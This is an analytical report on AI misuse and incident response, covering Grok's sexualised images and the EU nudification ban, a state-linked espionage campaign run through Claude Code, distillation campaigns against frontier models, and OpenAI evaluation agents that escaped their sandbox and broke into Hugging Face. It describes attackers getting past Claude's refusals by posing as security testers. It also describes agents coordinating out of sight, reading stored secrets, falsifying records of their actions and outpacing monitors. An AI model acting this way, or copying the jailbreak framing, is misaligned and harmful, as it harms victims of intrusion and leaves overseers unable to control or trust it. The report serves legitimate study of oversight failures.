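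Defenders of catastrophic-risk policies can reply that nobody designed them to govern content. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces them to voluntary documents that companies began publishing in September 2023, and to commitments that sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Capability thresholds, which METR (2025) lists as a common element, are badly suited to a harm that affects one person in one photograph at a time. A policy that covered every harm would probably handle none of them well.

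The reply is right about what the policies are for, but it depends on another policy covering content and on people enforcing that policy before a launch. According to former employees, xAI had little of either. The reply also fits xAI less well than its rivals, because xAI called its August document a Risk Management Framework, a broad title, and included a section on operational and societal risks. A reader could reasonably have expected the document to cover sexualised images, the most obvious risk of an image generator on a social network.

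### The EU ban on "nudification"

Musk's statement of 3 January treated the images as an offence by users. The EU has since made a rule that also treats them as a defect in the product. Members of the European Parliament called for a ban in January because of Grok, and EU negotiators provisionally agreed on one in May, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, said people had seen a gap in the law on deepfakes. Euronews (2026) reports that EU law had until then addressed deepfakes only indirectly, through privacy and transparency.

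The ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. A provider breaks the rule if it intends its system to make such material. It also breaks the rule if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate measures to prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For a large company, the fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An organisation or person that uses such a system breaks the rule only by using it to make such material.

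The EU ban treats foreseeable misuse as a deployment safety engineer would. It sets no minimum number of victims, and a company cannot rely on banning users afterwards. Providers need safeguards before they sell their systems, and *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. If the ban had applied in early January, xAI would have struggled to defend itself, because users could get the images with a simple request and complaints had been circulating since June.

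The ban may miss many of the images that caused the scandal. For adults, it covers "intimate parts" and sexually explicit activities, and it exempts edits that do not increase the exposure of intimate parts. It might therefore allow edits that put a clothed woman in a bikini. The Commission could clarify this in its guidelines, which are open for consultation in draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

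The new rule also covers more AI systems than the DSA. The DSA applies to platforms and search engines, so it could cover Grok inside X but not a separate undressing app, as Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* explains. The AI Act applies to the AI system wherever people use it. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The threat of a fine will probably affect a company like xAI, which has a large business to protect, more than sites that exist only to make these images.

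## Espionage and model copying through ordinary customer accounts

Spies and rival developers can misuse a model by opening accounts, paying for access and sending requests that mostly look like routine work. This is much less visible than the misuse of Grok, where anyone on X could see what users were asking for and a single request was usually enough to reveal the harm. Trust and safety teams normally monitor customer accounts, so they may be the first to find a foreign intelligence operation or a competitor copying the company's main product.

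### The campaign through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

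The attackers built software that split each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. People chose the targets and made a few later decisions, such as whether to start exploiting a weakness and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

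Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. It shows no calculation, so the figure is better read as a rough estimate that the agent did nearly all the hands-on work. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second. It also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. These mistakes slowed down the attackers, who had to check its results.

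Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The attackers got round that by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences, which worked long enough for them to launch the campaign. Anthropic eventually detected them through their sustained activity, and the Threat Intelligence team in Safeguards spent ten days mapping the operation. The company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

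Security specialists complained that outsiders could do little with the report. A consultant quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses, that other organisations can search for in their own logs. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies. Other researchers doubted that agents of the time could do so much alone, and were unimpressed by a handful of successes in 30 attempts.

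The complaint about the missing indicators is the most serious, because publishing them would have helped possible victims as well as sceptical readers. Without them, readers have only Anthropic's word for the attribution to China and the 80 to 90% figure. LeCun's remark is about motives and has little bearing on whether the attack happened. Anthropic also mentioned passwords that did not work, which it would have had little reason to do if it were inventing a story about frighteningly capable AI.

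### What a check on single messages misses

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers check each turn of a conversation, which makes sense when one answer could contain the dangerous part of a weapon recipe. A break-in may never involve such an answer. Each task the attackers gave Claude, such as listing the services on a network, looked legitimate in isolation, and security professionals ask for the same things every day.

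Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 customers who ask for this kind of work is an attacker, and that some feature of a message is ten times as common among attackers as among honest testers. Seeing that feature raises the chance that a customer is an attacker to only about 1 in 100, so a company that blocked everyone who showed it would turn away about 100 honest customers for each attacker. But if an investigator found five such features in one customer's activity, and they were independent, each would multiply the odds by ten, bringing them to about 100 to 1 in favour of an attack. Real features overlap, so the gain would be smaller. Even so, a few weeks of activity can provide strong evidence of an attack when no single message would justify a ban.

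The break-ins continue while the company waits for that evidence. The company also has to keep records longer and compare accounts with one another, which honest customers may dislike.

Even a complete record might not show whether the activity was legitimate, because a hired tester and a spy can do exactly the same things. The difference is whether the target agreed. The attackers told Claude that they had permission, and Claude could not check, though the target's security staff could have answered at once. This is a good argument for vetting customers who want to do security work, instead of relying on what they say in their messages. Anthropic planned such vetting in 2024 for users who needed looser limits.

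### Who held the pieces

Several groups each held part of the information and powers needed to stop the campaign. The people who build Claude Code knew what heavy but normal use looked like, and they could change which tools the agent was allowed to use and how fast. Safeguards staff had the classifiers and could ban accounts. Threat Intelligence could connect accounts to each other and to a particular group of hackers. The people who train Claude could make it less ready to believe what users said about their jobs. The victims' security staff had the logs of what the intruders touched, and only they could lock the intruders out.

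Anthropic credits Threat Intelligence with the investigation and does not say what part, if any, the Claude Code team played. It probably helped that the investigators were in Safeguards, the same department as the people who could act on the accounts. The hand-off to the victims was harder. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term use, and banning a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network. Warning the victims therefore probably mattered more than banning the accounts, although bans are the usual remedy in trust and safety. OpenAI's staff had faced a similar hand-off, to the police, over the Tumbler Ridge account.

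### Attacks with agents in autumn 2026

By the following autumn, government agencies were describing similar attacks from their own work. On 3 September the American signals-intelligence agency, the NSA (2026), warned that malicious actors were using AI to automate intrusions from start to finish.

On 3 November, Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts had not yet seen a matching increase in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). On 24 November, the agency said it had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using ready-made software for running agents, most often a package called Artex. Such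 packages began as tools for red teams, and attackers paired them with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers.

The NCSC was fairly calm about the technique. It said none of the weaknesses were new, the activity was noisy and so easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But it warned that later packages might be stealthier.

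Then, on 5 December, the FBI warned of campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide. It did not name the victims or the attackers (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American civilian networks, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI also listed 102 internet addresses and other traces of Artex (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Critics had wanted this kind of information from Anthropic a year before.

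This evidence greatly weakens the argument that agents could not do the work described in Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, though it does not confirm the details of that account. The number of cases at Anthropic has also grown, and a misuse report it published in September 2026 covers more than 30 groups.

The NCSC's findings also show that a developer's account team can do little about some attackers. The team cannot ban someone who runs an open model on their own computer. If an attacker buys access from a reseller, the developer sees only the reseller's account, where the attacker's requests may be mixed with many other people's.

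### Copying a model through its answers

Rival developers also buy from resellers, but their aim is to copy the model. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a standard way for developers to make cheaper versions of their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

According to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the think tank IAPS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published evidence in February 2026 of large distillation campaigns by Chinese companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that together generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

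| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought | How Anthropic traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Data attached to requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | The same kind of data matched senior employees' public profiles |
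| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | Technical traces, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell access. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

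A larger case followed in June. In a letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 28.8 million exchanges on almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, as many as a busy office worker might have. Some accounts must have been more active, especially if bans cut others short, but limiting each account's use would not have stopped the campaign.

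Checking messages one at a time works no better against model copying than it did against the spies. Anthropic's example of a typical distillation prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete, transparent reasoning. Any honest company might send the same request. It becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

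| Where one looks | The espionage campaign | Distillation | Who can look there |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | A routine technical job | A request for careful analysis | Classifiers |
| One account over time | Long, fast work on other organisations' systems | Repetitive work on a few valuable skills | Safeguards staff |
| Many accounts together | One group behind several accounts | Shared payment methods, synchronised timing | Threat-intelligence staff |
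| Outside the company | Intruders in the victims' logs | The same buyers at other developers | Victims, rivals, cloud companies, governments |

People outside an AI lab are sometimes the first to notice attempts to copy its models. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, as early as 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API (the connection that lets other software use a model). Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which is outside the company's AI lab, documented attempts to copy Gemini.

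### The American advisory and the Chinese reply

In a joint advisory published on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique but objected to bulk fraudulent accounts, evasion of regional limits and the extraction of reasoning that developers keep hidden.

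The advisory recommends that developers compare timing and behaviour across groups of accounts and look for new accounts that reach their maximum use immediately. It also calls for developers, cloud companies and resellers to share information, on the grounds that none of them sees a whole campaign. SecureWorld points out that nobody has said who would bring these competitors together, or what legal protection they would have.

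The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

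In November, Reuters gave a fuller account of the Chinese side, which AsiaOne republished as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Government documents encourage the technique but contain no instruction to use American models. At talks in Chengdu in July, US officials warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to an American official, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

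The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. The same official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without answers from American models, and the companies best placed to do that have little reason to publish the result.

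One project in the Reuters review shows how hard it is to distinguish research from copying. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They described the work openly in a paper. A few thousand questions would not trigger any system that looks for huge volumes of traffic.

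Some American specialists are sceptical of the alarm. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls distillation an industry standard. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects that people often assume distillation is theft. The complaint is also somewhat awkward because authors, artists and publishers are suing American developers for training models on their work without permission, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes. The fake accounts are easier to condemn than the copying because they break the terms of use, regardless of how a court rules on copying the models' answers.

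### Why no team owns it

Trust and safety can act on that breach of terms, but it has little other evidence of harm, because the requests look harmless and no user is complaining. A banned customer also soon returns under another name.

Distillation concerns weight-security teams because it gives a rival part of what a thief would gain by stealing the weights. But the rival never takes the weights, so the usual defences do not apply. RAND's higher security levels limit how much data can leave the servers that hold a model, whereas distillation uses the answers that the company provides to its customers.

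For catastrophic-risk staff, by contrast, the difficulty is that the harm they worry about may come from another company's model, which they do not control. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, explains that distillation can copy a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. Like stolen weights, the copy runs without the original developer's classifiers and account monitoring. Neither of Anthropic's ASL-3 standards addresses distillation.

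The loss of safeguards is easy to exaggerate. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February targeted coding, reasoning and tool use rather than biology, and classifiers that stop ordinary users from getting answers about weapons should also stop a distiller from collecting those answers. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the copied abilities may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

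Cyberattacks are the most worrying exception, because skill at coding and using tools is much of what an attacking agent needs. If a company distils those skills into a model and publishes the weights, anyone can run the model with the kind of software the NCSC described, and no developer can stop them by banning an account.

This is also a national security matter, which no company team can handle alone. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). An account team could hardly infer that purpose from the researchers' questions.

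Governments can investigate military ties, but their legal tools are poorly suited to the problem. Osmonbekov (2026) explained in Fortune that current American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation. When officials do apply the controls to models, they can affect far more users than intended. On 12 June, two days after Anthropic's letter about Alibaba, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because it feared that foreign military intelligence would use them. Anthropic then disabled them for customers everywhere, though Fable 5 was on sale again by September.

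### Answers made worse on purpose

Silent changes to a model's answers are the most contentious measure in the September advisory. The agencies suggest that developers reduce the depth of reasoning they give to suspected distillers, or vary its style and route, without telling the customer. Anyone who knew about the change could switch accounts. The agencies also want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Mistakes are likely, because a large business or someone running a benchmark can also send huge numbers of similar questions.

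Deliberately weakening the model for suspected distillers would involve most of a developer's safety teams and some others. Threat-intelligence staff would choose the accounts, researchers would make the model perform worse, and the product team would get the complaints. If the software mistook an outside tester for a distiller, the tester would evaluate a weaker model than the one on sale and might report that a dangerous model was safe. Someone therefore needs the authority to decide on such changes. The procedures for approving a release don't cover this, because the decisions come after release and concern particular customers. Anthropic says it is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without degrading the service for legitimate customers, which would avoid part of the problem if it works.

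In testimony to the US Senate in April, the policy researcher Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, warned against focusing too narrowly on distillation. Toner (2026) argued that some countermeasures could make American companies less competitive or take resources from work on other threats, and that developers should not use fear of copying as an excuse to withhold information about risks. She preferred measures that also help against other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse. The resellers are a good reason to take this advice, since both hackers and rival developers buy from them. An account team that learned to recognise a reseller's network could shut it down without first working out whether hackers or rival developers were using it.

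## The Hugging Face break-in: warnings that did not pass between OpenAI's teams

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI staff had noticed related behaviour three times in the preceding weeks, and each time testing either continued or soon resumed.

The evaluation, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. As is usual in capability evaluations, OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off. The models worked as agents that were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

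*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

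### Six weeks of warnings

Most of what outsiders know about the warnings comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew | How they classified it | Who could have stopped the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training used the message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team that OpenAI does not name | Unknown | OpenAI does not say |
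| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network | On-call responders | Part of an evaluation, which need not stop | Unclear, since the on-call staff gave advice |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken over an internal service the agents used | The security team and the leaders responsible for incidents | A security incident, which they fixed by repairing infrastructure | The responders, who took the service offline |
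| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed | Unknown | Problem repaired | OpenAI does not say who approved the restart |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody | Not classified | Nobody who knew |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face about an attack it had disclosed | Staff checking on OpenAI's own data | An attack on a supplier | The responders, had they known of a link |
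| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to the agents, and then to Hugging Face | Incident responders | Unexpected model behaviour, then the source of the attack | The responders, who stopped it |

The May warning is the hardest to assess because OpenAI has not said which team saw the behaviour, how that team interpreted it, or whether it told anyone. Researchers who train models might have found the behaviour familiar, because models often discover unintended ways to earn a reward, and the usual response is to fix the task. A security engineer would have been more worried, because it meant there was a gap in the boundary around the agents.

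By 27 June the evidence was stronger. Responders traced the alert to ExploitGym and saw that its agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The test did not call for agents to talk to each other or to move outside their own environments, so someone still needed to ask whether this activity belonged in it. Security teams often consider an alert settled once they trace it to a known internal source, since that means no outsider has broken in, and it was natural to expect odd network traffic from a test of hacking.

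OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" that stopping the run was not required. It does not say whom they advised, or whether anyone with more authority considered stopping the run.

On 5 July, by contrast, nobody treated the problem as harmless, and the response was quick and competent by the standards of information security. The internal service had failed the night before under the agents' heavy use, and responders discovered an unauthorised user with administrator privileges. They took the service offline that day, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. The next day they reported the underlying flaw to the software's maker.

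The rebuild also erased the message board, which responders had found eight days earlier. The leaders in charge didn't know the board existed. So at least one of the failures was within incident response, and the lack of communication between safety and security staff is only part of the explanation.

A deeper fault in the repair was that OpenAI relaunched the intruder itself, a research model, on the repaired system. A human intruder who had been shut out would have had to find a new way in. The model had been in training while agents could reach each other and the internet, and OpenAI later found that its training had rewarded some of this kind of behaviour. Rebuilding a server could not undo that training. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart, and had a new message board that afternoon. An alignment researcher involved in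 the repair might well have asked, before anyone ran the model again, what it had learned.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that it had already gone to the police, without knowing whose models were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached its data. By then OpenAI knew that its own agents had taken over an internal service less than two weeks earlier. It also knew that an unusually automated attacker had hit a company whose site its agents had visited in May, but nobody seems to have connected these facts.

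Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs only after another alert arrived on 19 July, and they took about five and a half hours to start. Meanwhile, the agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which had also found the name of OpenAI's internal service. The two security teams solved the case by comparing their findings.

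Responders stopped a run on 19 July, so they clearly had some power to do so, and OpenAI gives no sign that they had acquired it since June. The on-call staff probably lacked a rule on 27 June requiring them to use it. They also had poor tools for stopping runs. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by 23 July, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

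### Two response plans

OpenAI had written emergency procedures before these events. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets American and European rules on frontier models, names two of them.

A case under the AI Safety Incident Response Plan can begin with automated monitoring, an employee's warning, a user's complaint, or a call from a regulator or journalist. Staff then decide whether it is an AI safety incident and how severe it is, and notify the appropriate teams. After containing the problem, they look for its root cause and may hold a review. The Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan is described in a single sentence, which adds only that some of the incidents it covers may also have to be reported to the authorities.

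The framework has no public rule for events that fall under both plans. It would have allowed the unnamed team to report its May observation under the safety plan, since employees can report incidents and the definition of loss of control includes a model that evades its developer's controls. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July came from security and infrastructure monitoring, so they went to people trained to look for intruders. OpenAI has not said whether anyone opened a case under the safety plan before 19 July.

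The choice of plan affects the questions that people ask. Security responders usually want to know what an attacker reached and how to close the route, and on 5 July OpenAI's responders answered both questions. Safety investigators would also have to find out why the model acted as it did and whether it would do so again. Safety and security had reported to different executives since March, so no single executive below the chief executive was responsible for all of an incident that raised both sets of questions.

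OpenAI now accepts part of this diagnosis. It writes in the technical report that agents can behave in ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and that responding may take specialists in alignment, safety, security and the later stages of training. That is true, but it excuses the company a little too easily. Taking over an internal service without permission fits the security category, and responders rightly classified it that way, but they needed a second category as well.

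OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on the same day, and they differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. The technical report concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, uses "should have" in the same sentence.

### The new rules for escalation

OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company was also preparing for Astra. But its changes to incident response closely follow the failures of May to July. Some of these changes were in use by late August, while others were still plans.

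| Change | State in late August 2026 | Where it might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that go to researchers and security engineers together | In use | Late May and 27 June |
| A pause unless responders can dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | In force | 27 June |
| Automatic shutdown if nobody answers an alert | In development | Nowhere obvious, since staff did answer |
| Tools that find and halt evaluations across the company | In development | 19 July, and the week after |
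| Set triggers for escalation, graded by severity | In development | Late May and 27 June |
| A list of teams that must join the response | Planned | 5 July |
| Defined decision rights | Planned | 27 June, and the restart on 7 July |

The planned decision rights cover who may pause or end a run, isolate systems, warn outsiders and approve a restart. The right to approve a restart may be the most valuable. On 7 July somebody had to judge that the evaluations were safe to resume, and a person explicitly assigned that decision would have had a reason to ask the security team, the people running ExploitGym and the people who trained the model what each of them knew.

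Shared alerts address the problem that a researcher and a security engineer can see the same behaviour and draw different conclusions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its software spots something worrying, and staff then have 30 minutes to dismiss the alert. If both periods ran their full length, an agent could work for about an hour before a pause. That is much shorter than the five and a half hours of 19 July, but still long for agents that, by OpenAI's account, went from controlling one part of Hugging Face's systems to several clusters of computers in under 13 hours.

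The new 30-minute rule also requires staff to stop an evaluation unless they can show that nothing is wrong. On 27 June, the evaluation had continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

But the new rule's effect depends largely on what counts as a false alarm. The responders of 27 June correctly attributed the activity to an evaluation. If that is enough to dismiss an alert, the new rule would have produced the same decision in less time. OpenAI would need to tell its staff that an alert is false only if the agent stayed within its permitted limits, whoever launched it and for whatever purpose. The proposed triggers should help, because they include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The late-May observations fit both descriptions. Whether they would have led to a pause depends on the severity OpenAI assigns to each trigger, which it hadn't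 settled when it published the report.

OpenAI is adding the new protocol to its AI safety plan, which creates another weak point. The June and July alerts reached security staff, who will need to recognise when a case also falls under that plan. OpenAI says it is centralising its incident response, which could solve this if one group receives every alert and knows both sets of procedures.

### Would the present monitors have caught it?

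OpenAI says that if its new monitoring system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The system relies on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works, along with the actions it takes.

OpenAI wasn't running its old monitors on the evaluations, so they could not have detected the agents' behaviour there. Before the incident, it used them on many of its main training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents. It now requires monitors for every training run or evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. This wider coverage is an improvement regardless of how good the monitoring software is.

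There are decent reasons to believe the claim. The agents described their actions openly. One wrote, as it worked, that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and that this was "potentially outside intended scope". Wijk and colleagues found that agents often aimed to falsify the record of their actions but showed little sign of trying to disguise their reasoning. The claim is also fairly modest, because the agents returned to the internet more than three days before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. A monitor could have missed their activity for two days and still given a day's notice.

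The main reason for doubt is that when OpenAI went back through the records, it improved its monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches) specifically for the kinds of behaviour in this incident. OpenAI does not say whether the monitor it has deployed includes those improvements. If it does, testing it on July's records shows little about how well it would catch behaviour OpenAI had not already studied. It would be more informative to test the monitor from before the incident on the same records, or the improved one on another company's incident, but neither of OpenAI's accounts gives such a result.

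They don't give a false alarm rate either, and a monitor that flagged everything would also have caught the July activity. False alarms are a bigger problem in a hacking test, where agents are supposed to think about attacks. Suppose a batch of evaluations had 20,000 agents, which is plausible given that OpenAI launched tens of thousands in July, and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them as severe. Staff would get 200 false alerts, each with its own half-hour to investigate. People in that position soon learn to dismiss alerts quickly.

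The accounts of tampering also seem to conflict slightly. Wijk and colleagues report that, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had faked small parts. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both may be right if the agents altered a different record from the one the monitors read, but monitoring depends on that difference.

Even a perfect monitor would only have paged staff. The security alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, giving OpenAI far more notice than the new monitor would have, but the run continued. An extra alert on 9 or 10 July would have helped only if its recipients had acted differently from their colleagues in June. The 30-minute rule is therefore probably more useful than the monitor, at least if staff follow it when a launch is close.

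### Haste or structure?

Some OpenAI employees think the company was in too much of a hurry. Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The Times saw the messages. The two employees, who remained anonymous, said the company took no further precautions.

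Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised concerns about security practices even before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Outside researchers told the Times that they had found ways to read employees' internal messages and that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting, also cites Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of a security company. He said OpenAI's security was about what one would expect of a laboratory that had grown astonishingly fast and cared more about beating its competitors than protecting its infrastructure.

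OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and promptly addresses flaws that researchers report. He also conceded that it needed to improve faster (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*).

The emails weaken the case for blaming the divisions between teams, because a clear warning reached people with the authority to act and they turned it down. The warning was also right about the gap in monitoring, since the chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the evaluations that went wrong. According to 凤凰网's summary, staff said that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, while Sam Altman was not deeply involved. If so, it was fairly clear who could have ordered more monitoring.

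Haste does not explain everything either. The research model behind most of the attack was never going to be a product, so no launch date depended on it directly, though models meant for release went through similar tests. A deadline also does not explain why the leaders handling the incident on 5 July did not know about a message board that responders had already found, since telling them would have taken only a few minutes.

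The two explanations, haste and unclear responsibility, complement each other. When a company is in a hurry and nobody has a clear duty to stop a test, the test continues by default. Haste can explain why OpenAI left the evaluations without its best monitors, and perhaps why it restarted them only two days after discovering the takeover. Unclear responsibility can explain why three groups of staff each saw part of the problem but none put the parts together.

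How well the remedies work will depend on the mix. Lists of teams and decision rights should help staff who would have stopped the run if they had known more. They will do less if the executives who hold those rights still want the tests finished on time. A default pause offers some protection, because an impatient executive has to overrule it openly and answer for the result. OpenAI did accept expensive delays in August and September, when it paused some training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it was then under intense public scrutiny. The rules have not yet been tested before a launch when scrutiny is low.

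### What the outside review left out

OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risk of losing control of AI, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it.

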